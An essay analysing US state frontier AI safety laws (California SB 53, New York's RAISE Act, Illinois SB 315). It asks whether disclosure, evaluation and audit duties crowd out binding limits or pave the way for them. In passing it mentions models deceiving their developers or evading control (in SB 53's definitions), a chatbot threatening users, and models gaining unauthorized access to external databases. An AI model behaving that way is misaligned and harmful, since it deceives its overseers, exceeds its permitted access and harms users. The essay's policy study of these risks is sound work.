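# Does transparency-first AI governance take the place of binding limits?

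## What transparency laws require, and what a binding limit would add

Transparency-first AI governance begins with duties to disclose, report and evaluate, and leaves limits on conduct for later, if at all. Three American states have laws of this kind: California with SB 53, New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. All three apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Legislators usually identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use for training. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Congress has passed nothing comparable. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Jonathan Tam's overview for the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan bills, with provisions ranging from incident reporting to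 mechanisms for shutting down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, might override parts of the state laws, depending on its final wording, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The dispute over transparency laws is mostly about how they affect later regulation. Critics think they use up the attention and political will that stricter rules would need. Defenders think they produce the evidence and institutions needed to write stricter rules well. Judging between these views requires knowing what "stricter" means here.

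### Four steps, from disclosure to limits

A *disclosure duty* is a legal duty to publish information or give it to an authority, whatever the information shows. A company that publishes an alarming report on time has fully complied.

An *evaluation duty* is a legal duty to test a model or have it tested, whether or not the law attaches a consequence to the result. For example, a Massachusetts Senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Anthropic backed the bill, while OpenAI backed a narrower version.

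In a *third-party audit*, an independent outsider checks whether a company has done what a rule or its own policy requires. The auditor of a frontier developer may review documents, interview staff and check internal controls without testing any model.

A *binding limit* is a legal rule that forbids an act, sets a standard that a company must meet, or lets an authority stop a model, with penalties for breach. For example, a manufacturer may not sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it, even if the manufacturer has been open about the side effects.

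The order is rough, since outside testing every four months could burden a developer more than a yearly audit of a thin policy. A binding limit is more clearly distinct from the measures below it, because a company can fully meet duties to disclose, test and undergo audits and still release a dangerous model.

### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines anyone who trains such a model as a frontier developer. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

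The law covers rare and very severe events. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover discrimination by a hiring tool, for example.

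Every large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework covers ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects its model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model). Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. For smaller developers, this report contains little more than a release date, a list of languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact whatever would expose trade secrets or endanger public safety.

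Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from their internal use of a model, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. Employees who work on such risks may take their concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate.

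Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Between the two signings, legislators replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final text, in a bill from the New York State Senate (2026), shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services to run the law. That office may add further reporting and publication duties by rule. The text has no whistleblower section.

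When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, no other American jurisdiction required an independent audit of an AI developer's safety practices, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the whistleblower and registration duties begin in 2027 and the framework and audit requirements in 2028.

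| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
| Large developer | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
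| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California has since moved toward outside checks as well. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on independent verification organizations. A week later, he issued an executive order that speeds up the bills' implementation and also addresses kill switches, mechanisms for shutting a model down, as Ya Libnan reported.

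### What the state still cannot do

No official may, under any of the three statutes, approve or refuse a model before release, reject a framework as too weak, set the capability level at which a developer must stop, or order a model off the market. The remedy for breaching the safety duties is a civil penalty, which the state's Attorney General must win in court. SB 53 provides for injunctions, but only to protect whistleblowers. The law firm Akerman likens SB 315, the Illinois act, to federal securities law. The Act requires companies to disclose, but its text gives the state no power to judge which models are good or bad. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups all three laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

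New York and Illinois have one outright prohibition, which bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a binding limit in form, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, so a company with a hazardous model can still comply. The penalty for not having a statement is $1,000 a day.

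In all three states, the provision closest to a real limit makes large developers liable to the penalties in the table if they break their own frameworks. If a company publishes a promise not to release any model above a certain capability level without certain safeguards, and then releases one without them, the Attorney General can sue over the release itself, even if every report was accurate and on time.

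A company's framework still differs from a limit set by law, because the company writes it. SB 53 lists the topics that a framework must address but sets no minimum for any of them, so each large developer chooses its own danger thresholds. Nothing in the text stops a developer from raising a threshold that its newest model has just crossed, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Because a precise promise is easier to prove broken than a vague one, the company that commits itself most clearly takes on the most legal risk. A $1 million penalty for a breach is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, although SB 53 leaves open how a court would count violations.

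According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the purpose of an Illinois-style audit is likewise to confirm that companies comply with their own standards.

### One model under four regimes

Suppose a large frontier developer finishes training a model in March and plans to release it in June. In April, its safety staff find that the model can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a biological weapon, about as well as an expert could.

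Under a disclosure duty like California's, the public would learn of the finding in June, from a summary, perhaps redacted, in the transparency report released with the model. If employees were already using the model internally, the company would also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from that use, on the agreed schedule. The finding would not count as a critical safety incident, so the 15-day reporting deadline would not apply. Three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require that harm has already happened, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. SB 53 would not let officials delay the release, though they could seek a penalty afterwards if the company had broken a promise in its framework. Under a disclosure duty alone, a company that had never run the test would have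 had nothing to report.

An evaluation duty closes that last loophole by requiring the company to test for the capability. If outsiders do the testing, as the Massachusetts bill would require, the company is no longer the only party that knows the results. A weak test could still miss the capability entirely. Even with a good test, the June release goes ahead if the law attaches no consequence to the result, though the people watching it are better informed.

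Under an Illinois-style audit, an outsider would compare the company's conduct with its framework once a year. If the company had promised in its framework to put strong filters on biological questions for a model this capable, but released the model without them, the auditor would record a material deviation. The Attorney General could then sue for up to $1 million for a first violation. SB 315 penalizes skipping the audit and breaking the framework, but it has no separate penalty for a bad audit report. If the company had set its danger threshold just above what this model can do, the auditor might find nothing to report. In either case, the model could have been in public use for months before the audit.

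The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), set a binding limit. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damages, through means that included biological weapons. Deployment included most of the developer's own use of the model, but not training or testing. The Attorney General could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 2026 amendment repealed these provisions.

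Under such a rule the June release would be unlawful unless the company first reduced the risk to a reasonable level, and a court could stop it. But the text did not define "unreasonable". No official had to approve a model in advance, so the company would have made the first judgment about its own product. The company had to keep its test results on record but had no general duty to send them to the state, and an Attorney General who never heard about the April finding would have had no reason to go to court in May. A licensing rule would close that gap by requiring the company to show its tests to an authority and wait for an answer. In every version, someone outside the company needs to know what the tests found before anyone can enforce the limit, and disclosure, evaluation and audit duties supply that information.

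A binding limit needs such information, but laws that supply it will not necessarily lead to a limit. Legislators may build on these laws, or treat them as proof that they have dealt with the problem. The laws may also have no effect either way, with a disaster, an election or the companies' lobbying deciding the matter instead. The question is therefore whether adopting disclosure duties, evaluation duties and third-party audits makes a binding limit on frontier AI more likely, less likely, or neither.

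## The critics' case: reporting takes the place of limits

Most people who make this case also want disclosure duties, but object to passing them alone. Law professor Woodrow Hartzog told a US Senate subcommittee in his *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023) that transparency rules, bias mitigation and ethics principles were "necessary but not sufficient", and called them "AI half-measures".

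No critic sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together from several of them, it runs like this:

1. Duties to disclose, test and undergo audits do not prevent serious harm by themselves, because a company can fulfill them and carry on as before.
2. Preventing the worst harms takes limits on what companies may build and release. Hartzog asks for "bright-line rules" and, for the most dangerous designs, "outright prohibitions".
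3. Passing the duties without the limits makes the limits less likely, or weaker when they come.
4. The limits would otherwise have had a real chance.

Critics conclude that a law containing only reporting duties can leave the public worse protected than a longer fight for binding limits would, so legislators should not pass one on its own.

The critics focus on the first two premises and say little about the fourth. The third premise combines four mechanisms. Legislators and advocates may run out of time for anything stronger (attention). A new law may lead people to think someone has dealt with the problem (reassurance). A weak statute may bar stronger ones (legal closure). Companies may meet a reporting duty with paperwork that changes nothing (symbolic compliance).

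### What SB 53 leaves out

The most specific support for the first premise comes from critics of SB 53, California's disclosure law. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the law on a four-level scale against ten principles from the AI Life Cycle Core Principles, a framework for responsible AI. It rates SB 53 no higher than "partial" on any of them.

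| Principle | Rating | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Vague | No ban on deployment, no real-time monitoring |
| Accountability | Vague | No independent audit |
| Governance | Vague | No dedicated regulator with binding authority |
| Human-centered | Vague | No required ability to shut a model down |
| Reliability | Vague | No continuous validation |
| Security | Partial | No specified threat model, no mandatory red teaming (simulated attacks) |
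| Transparency | Partial | No check that readers understand the disclosures |
| Cooperation | Partial | No duty to join a body that shares security information |
| Data stewardship | Absent | Nothing on the origin or quality of training data |
| Explainability | Absent | No duty to explain how a model works |

The ratings depend heavily on the choice of principles. SB 53 deals only with rare catastrophes, so it predictably does not cover the ownership of training data. The ratings for safety, accountability and governance matter more here. According to the gap analysis, SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, had a stronger provision for each: a ban on some deployments for safety, mandatory audits for accountability and a regulatory board for governance.

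*California's Disclosure Gambit*, a companion essay from Stanford Law School, scores SB 53 on four of the principles using a different, five-point scale, and the law averages 1.75. The essay's central complaint is that SB 53 requires companies to describe what they do but not to prove that it works. It argues that California chose disclosure partly because disclosure duties cost companies money and take up executives' time without threatening their business models. It adds that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels did not solve obesity. These examples are weak evidence, because a rule can reduce a harm without ending it, and the essay does not estimate what would have happened without the rules.

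In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considered whether SB 53 would work as a federal law. It called the act a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national framework. Its main objection is that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check them, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group expects this to catch only fairly egregious cases. It also cites the expert report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned, which found that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification.

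The group found three other gaps. SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a company could in effect publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing. No agency can update the main definitions without a new law. And no one has emergency powers, and a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it unless it has promised to in its own framework.

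Part of this criticism is out of date. Illinois now requires yearly audits, starting in 2028, and California has since passed two bills on independent verification. The objection about standards still holds in all three states with frontier laws, because better checking makes a company's promises more reliable but no stricter. That objection also supports the first premise most directly.

### Attention

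The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made the attention argument in a 2023 report on algorithmic audits, impact assessments and rules that give researchers access to company data. The systems it covers are mainly social media platforms and software that makes decisions about people, and it hardly discusses frontier models.

The institute said government and civil society were putting disproportionate energy into these tools, often to the exclusion of other remedies. As a result, it said, the tools were "displacing structural approaches" that would force companies to change more. It also noted that industry was contributing to this. Microsoft, Google and others had launched their own auditing initiatives, and at a 2022 House hearing a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature while supporting voluntary frameworks.

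Reporting rules can take the place of limits simply because time is short. The few legislative staff and advocates who define an audit, decide who may perform one and write the implementing rules would otherwise be drafting a ban. State legislatures are the most vulnerable to this. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Against AI Half Measures*, point out that state lawmakers often handle many issues at once, in short sessions and with little staff, and advise them to start from strong proposals.

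AI Now gave no count of bills, staff or budgets, so its claim about displacement is an informed impression. Two of its own observations are evidence against the claim. It conceded that process rules are more politically feasible because industry objects to them less, which suggests that some of the stricter rules might have failed anyway. It also credited outside audits, such as the 2018 Gender Shades study of commercial face-analysis software, with spurring campaigns against AI harms. In those cases, information seems to have increased the attention available. The institute has not softened its view of the industry since. In September 2026, in a comment listed under AI Now Institute's *Related Press*, co-executive director Amba Kak called for "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job".

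If the attention mechanism is real, legislatures that pass a disclosure law should go on to produce fewer bills with limits than similar legislatures that did not pass one. Advocacy groups should also move staff from campaigning for limits to helping with implementation. It would count against the mechanism if the same sponsors returned the next session with stronger bills, especially if they used the first law's reports to argue for them.

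### Reassurance

Hartzog warned the Senate that half measures risk giving "the impression that our rules are sufficient and that lawmakers have done enough". In his view, they give lawmakers a false sense of security and lead the public to think that new AI systems give little cause for worry. Because his claim is about what people believe, it would hold even if legislators had all the time they needed.

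His examples came mostly from privacy and from systems that make decisions about people, such as lending and facial recognition tools. The 2025 article extends the argument to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is much closer to SB 53. The order called for disclosure of reports on the training of powerful general models. Hartzog and colleagues call its measures bare-minimum "guardrails" and say that state and federal proposals of this kind may fail to protect people while making the rules seem adequate. The Stanford essay likewise concludes that SB 53 would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight".

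None of these critics measured what legislators or voters believed before and after such a law passed. Hartzog cited the history of privacy law, where he said companies turned procedural checks into box-checking. That history may explain why those laws did little, but it does not show that they made anyone complacent. At least one official, Newsom, was not reassured by SB 53, even though he signed it. He said that it "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

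Reporting can also reassure legislators more mildly, so that they accept that limits may be needed but want to see what the reports show first. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, explain why this wait can be long. Industries facing regulation have repeatedly called for more evidence to delay it, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s. The paper compares a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress, that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress objected to an AI bill's emphasis on hypothetical risks.

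Critics also argue that the available evidence is lopsided, because companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Unprecedented harms also leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

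Critics of transparency-first laws can use this diagnosis, but the paper's remedy supports such laws. Casper and colleagues separate *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By their count, the United States had only one of the 15 in place in February 2025, a government institute for AI safety. California has since enacted several of the others through SB 53.

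Their reply to industry's fear that process rules will lead to substantive ones also counts against the crowding-out argument. They write that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. That is a prediction about how legislators respond to evidence, and their own examples from tobacco and climate show legislators responding slowly.

If disclosure laws reassure the public, people who learn that one has passed should support a binding limit less than people who hear nothing about it, which survey experiments can test. Among legislators, opponents of a limit should cite the existing law as a reason to vote no, and undecided members should then vote with them. Opponents citing the law is weak evidence by itself, since a determined opponent would otherwise find another argument. In a milder form of the effect, opponents would ask for more evidence each time the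 required reports supply some.

### Legal closure

This mechanism works through the text of the statute and the difficulty of amending it, not through anyone's attention or beliefs. Americans for Responsible Innovation raised it by comparing California with Congress. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, and SB 53 directs a state agency to recommend changes to the law's key definitions each year, so a weak first version can improve. Changing a federal law can take years even when everyone agrees it needs changing. The group feared that Congress would adopt SB 53's terms and "lock in a standard that cannot keep up". It wanted any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers and what they must report.

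The more serious version involves preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. If a federal disclosure act sets a ceiling, no state may go further. The 1965 federal act that required a warning on cigarette packs, for example, barred states from requiring other warnings on the packs. Only states have passed frontier AI laws in the US so far, so a ceiling would stop the only legislatures that have acted from adding stricter rules.

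A disclosure law can also block lawsuits. The AI Now report criticized the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a Senate proposal, because it would have protected platforms from certain legal claims in exchange for giving researchers data. Courts can penalize dangerous conduct where legislatures have set no limit, so this immunity would remove another way to restrain it.

Of the four mechanisms, legal closure is the easiest to check. It would happen if Congress enacted a statute that imposed reporting duties, barred stricter state rules and contained no federal limit. A statute that set only a minimum and left states free to exceed it would be evidence against the mechanism. Congress has passed neither kind of statute, so for now legal closure is a risk in proposed bills, and nothing in SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 stops the state that passed it from adopting a limit next year.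 A slower form could occur without preemption if Congress passed a disclosure law and its definitions stayed the same as the technology changed.

### Symbolic compliance

The most developed evidence for this mechanism comes from employment law. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman asks why discrimination persists in American workplaces when virtually all companies have policies against it. She argues that because the law is broad and ambiguous, managers decide what compliance means in practice, and they often settle on policies, offices and training programs that leave established patterns of discrimination in place. Lawyers and judges come to treat the existence of these structures as a sign that the employer is fair. The companies' own idea of compliance thus becomes part of the law that was meant to govern them, a process Edelman calls legal endogeneity.

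*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated from the mere presence of structures such as grievance procedures. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same cases to test whether this affected who won. Trained law students recorded how each opinion treated 45 kinds of policy and procedure. They counted a judge as deferring only when the judge relied on a structure without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred, and the pattern was strongest in opinions by liberal judges.

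Krieger and colleagues illustrate such deference with Leopold v. Baccarat, a ruling from 2000, just after their sample ends. A woman said that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy told her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged both flaws and still ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

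The 2015 study is observational, and its controls for the type of claim, the court and the plaintiff cannot fully rule out that judges defer more readily when an employee's case is already weak. The theory also has limits. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a review essay, argues that management's reshaping of the law is not always detrimental. Krieger and colleagues themselves report earlier research in which diversity training and evaluations did little, but agreements that held companies accountable for hiring or promotion goals and timetables did increase the number of women and minority managers.

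Edelman's findings have a clear parallel in AI disclosure laws, under which each company writes its own framework. AI Now found something similar in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires platform audits without specifying a method, and the consulting firm Deloitte proposed to apply its own. But the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is a binding limit, since it forbids discrimination outright, with liability for breach. Edelman's evidence therefore concerns companies and courts weakening a limit whose terms were vague. It supports precise rules over vague ones more than it supports limits over disclosure. Companies and courts could have weakened New York's original ban on releases that posed an "unreasonable risk" in the same way, while a 72-hour deadline for incident reports is hard to meet with token compliance.

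Symbolic compliance explains why a disclosure law might achieve little, but unlike the other mechanisms, it hinders limits only if legislators or courts mistake compliance paperwork for results.

If the critics are right, companies covered by these laws should keep the same danger thresholds, safeguards and release dates as before, while producing more documents. Several large developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, so the existence of a framework doesn't show whether the law changed anything. The first enforcement cases will also test the critics' explanation, since a court could ask whether a company's safeguards worked or simply accept that it had a framework. That explanation would look doubtful if a company held back a model because the law had made its promises enforceable, or if an Attorney General won a penalty from a company that broke its promises.

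### How the mechanisms can come apart

Each of the four mechanisms can fail while another holds. A federal ceiling would stop a state legislature from adopting stricter limits even if it had plenty of time and understood the weaknesses of its disclosure law. Legislators could move on to other subjects after passing such a law even if voters remained just as worried. If journalists showed that companies' reports were empty, symbolic compliance might even increase demand for limits. Evidence from opinion experiments that people keep supporting strict rules would therefore weaken the case that disclosure reassures the public, but it would not affect the case for the other three mechanisms.

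All four also rely on the fourth premise, that a limit could otherwise have passed. California's record gives this premise little support. SB 1047 failed in 2024, a year before SB 53 became law, and the Stanford gap analysis itself says the political process had rejected the stronger provisions. New York's record supports it better, because Governor Hochul signed a real limit before legislators replaced it with language taken largely from California's act. The critics would still have to show that the limit would have survived if there had been no milder California text to copy.

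## The case for transparency first: evidence and institutions come before limits

Defenders of transparency-first laws think that legislators do not yet know enough to write good limits, and that a modest law can help them learn. Much of their case comes from three documents with overlapping authors. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) called for more research and more transparency in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto, set out the principles that legislators drew on for SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and 12 others, is a guide to implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

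### The argument

In terms close to the authors' own, it runs like this:

1. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first.
2. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and publish too little of it.
3. "Highly committal policy" should rest on strong evidence, because a law written without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good.
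4. Duties to disclose, to report incidents and to open models to outside testing produce that evidence at modest cost.
5. The same duties build the institutions that can check what companies claim.
6. Policymakers can then use the evidence and the institutions to decide whether they need stricter rules, and to write them well.

Defenders of transparency-first governance conclude that legislators should adopt transparency duties now as a first step. Shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, presented the law as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

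This conclusion leaves open whether limits will follow. The California Report argues for no particular law, and presents information about safety practices as a way to help governments judge whether to intervene further. Singer and his co-writers are more definite in *Trust but Verify*, writing that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Even so, they promise only better decisions, and legislators with better evidence could still decide against a limit.

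The second premise has the strongest support. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they disclose. They averaged 47 percent on risks, 31 percent on measures to reduce those risks and 15 percent on the effects of models after release. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish some of this information.

Critics who already consider limits necessary will mostly reject the third premise. Transformer, an AI newsletter, observed that many of the people calling for evidence-based policy doubted catastrophic risks and opposed SB 1047. For them, the call for evidence was a reason to leave those risks alone. The California Report sets a lower bar for evidence than the 2024 paper. It accepts simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison, and points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the harm. By November 2026,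 Singer and his colleagues could point to models that had exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. The premise still needs to specify how much evidence is enough. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues left that to a future blueprint that would match policy responses to conditions such as a model reaching a specific capability.

Some of the history in the California Report also supports the critics. The report describes how the internet's designers left security gaps that researchers had pointed out by the 1970s. In 1988, a graduate student's program spread to between 5 and 10 percent of connected machines in a day, and the gaps remained after the scandal. The report concludes that governments should act early because "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". Critics fear the same kind of lock-in from a weak first statute. Tobacco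 companies lobbied for a one-line warning on cigarette packs and against a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. The report's three examples of success, pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, all involved binding standards.

Because the approach trusts companies to design their own risk management, it matters where its advocates work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California Report while president of the Carnegie Endowment and helped write *Trust but Verify*. He has since joined Anthropic, a developer that SB 53 covers. Dean Ball, who served on the later report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Two more of its writers have moved to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and Michael Chen now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports SB 53 requires. All five finished their work on the report before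 they moved. Bommasani was still at Stanford in September 2025, when Stanford HAI's *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World* (2025) described the *Science* paper in which he and 19 other scholars restated the case. The moves show companies and the state recruiting from the same small pool of experts, though they do not refute the argument.

### How an early measure can clear the way for a stricter one

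The sixth premise assumes that a weak law can lead to a strong one. The best-developed account of how that happens is policy sequencing, which comes from climate policy. Pahle, Burtraw and six colleagues set out the model at length in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017) and illustrated it with Germany and California in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018).

They start from the fact that most economists favor a carbon price, while most governments adopt subsidies and technology standards. In their model, several obstacles each limit how strict a policy can be, and the tightest limit determines the strictest policy possible. An early policy that weakens the most restrictive obstacle allows a stricter policy at the next stage, up to the limit set by the next obstacle. The table lists their four obstacles, and its last column extends the scheme to AI, which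 they did not discuss.

| Obstacle | Early measure in climate policy | How it helps | Nearest counterpart in AI disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Subsidies and protected markets for solar and wind power | Producers learn, prices fall and higher targets become affordable | Companies build testing and reporting systems, so later testing duties cost less |
| Distribution of gains and losses | Support for renewable energy companies, exemptions for heavy industry | New companies defend the policy and old opponents soften | Auditors and evaluators gain an interest in regulation |
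| Institutions | New tasks for agencies that already do related work | Staff gain expertise and legislators come to trust them | State offices receive and study reports |
| Free riding by other jurisdictions | Linked carbon markets, shared standards | Less business moves to places with laxer rules | New York and Illinois adopt laws modeled on California's |

In Germany, cost became less of an obstacle to solar power. In 2000, solar needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. The government guaranteed producers a fixed price, giving them a protected market in which to learn. As costs fell toward those of fossil fuels, the government raised its target for renewables from 20 percent of electricity by 2020 to at least 80 percent by 2050.

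*What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018), a Legal Planet blog post by one of the researchers, argues that policymakers should choose today's measure by asking what blocks the stricter one. A disclosure law is therefore a good first step if the main obstacle is ignorance, but it may do nothing to overcome opposition from companies.

Pahle and colleagues would not accept a strict law following a weak one as enough to prove a sequence. An analyst has to show that an obstacle existed, explain how the earlier policy weakened it, and show that a stricter policy resulted. They also warn that a first step can divert governments from the goal or create new obstacles. German renewable energy companies, which owe their strength to subsidies, have opposed replacing those subsidies with a stricter carbon price. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing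 among the world's largest emitters*, found a consistent pattern of such sequences, but a pattern in timing cannot by itself meet Pahle and colleagues' test.

Reporting has only a supporting role in the theory. Most of the early measures that Pahle and colleagues describe changed prices or who profited. They value monitoring because it helps governments learn and so leave a bad path. Defenders of transparency-first AI governance therefore have to show that information can achieve what money did in the climate cases, and they offer four ways it might.

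### Records that rule-makers and courts can use

Published frameworks, test summaries and incident reports show what companies found and what they did about it. Regulators can use them to see where current rules fall short and which companies to investigate. Incident reports can also reveal harms that legislators did not anticipate. Bommasani and colleagues advise California to start with a narrow definition of a reportable event and revise it as reports come in. Legislators have done something similar with the state's data breach law, amending it several times to cover more kinds of information.

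Courts can use the same records. Cigarette makers had confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research, but it took decades of lawsuits to make that research public. A 1998 settlement then cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. If companies had to disclose such findings as they made them, judges and legislators would not have to wait for a lawsuit to uncover them.

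Reporting rules still depend on people filing the reports and others reading them. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They also favor public disclosure, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm from a technology. But these groups cannot request California's incident reports. Bommasani and colleagues answer the objection that disclosure may become "transparency washing" by saying that governments need a concrete plan for analyzing the information and acting on it. None of the three state laws contains a plan for moving from reports to limits.

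The clearest sign that this mechanism works would be a limit or court ruling that depends on a fact the public or the state learned only because the law forced a company to report it. A limit that followed a newspaper investigation or a voluntary company report would not show this, since the investigation or report could have appeared without the law.

### Staff and offices that learn the industry

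Someone in government has to know the technology well enough to draft a limit and defend it in court. A reporting law gives an office a reason to hire such people. In climate policy, agencies drew on expertise they had built through earlier work. California's Air Resources Board had regulated air pollution for decades before it took on climate policy, so it already had an expert staff and a working relationship with the legislature. Germany set up its environment ministry in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, mainly to handle nuclear safety. The ministry took over a small law on renewable power in 1991 and used what it learned to design the much larger law of 2000.

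An office can also process paperwork for years without gaining much influence. Germany's emissions trading authority has about 160 staff, but Pahle and colleagues report that its role has been mainly administrative and that it does little to shape later policy. Reading reports well is also expensive. Bommasani and colleagues report an estimated cost in the billions of dollars over ten years for running the federal system for mandatory cyber-incident reports, though they think the benefits are probably larger.

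For AI, the clearest test will be the new office that runs New York's RAISE Act. If such offices matter, we can expect this one to hire people who can test models themselves, publish its own analysis of what companies send it, and help draft stricter bills that legislators take up. An office that mainly logs submissions, or keeps losing its technical staff to the companies it oversees, would be closer to the German authority.

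### A market of outside evaluators

A rule against releasing models above a certain danger level is useless unless someone can measure the danger. Singer et al. note that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety tests before they allow its deployment. If the law creates steady demand for outside checks, people will start organizations to supply them, and a later limit can rely on those organizations' tests.

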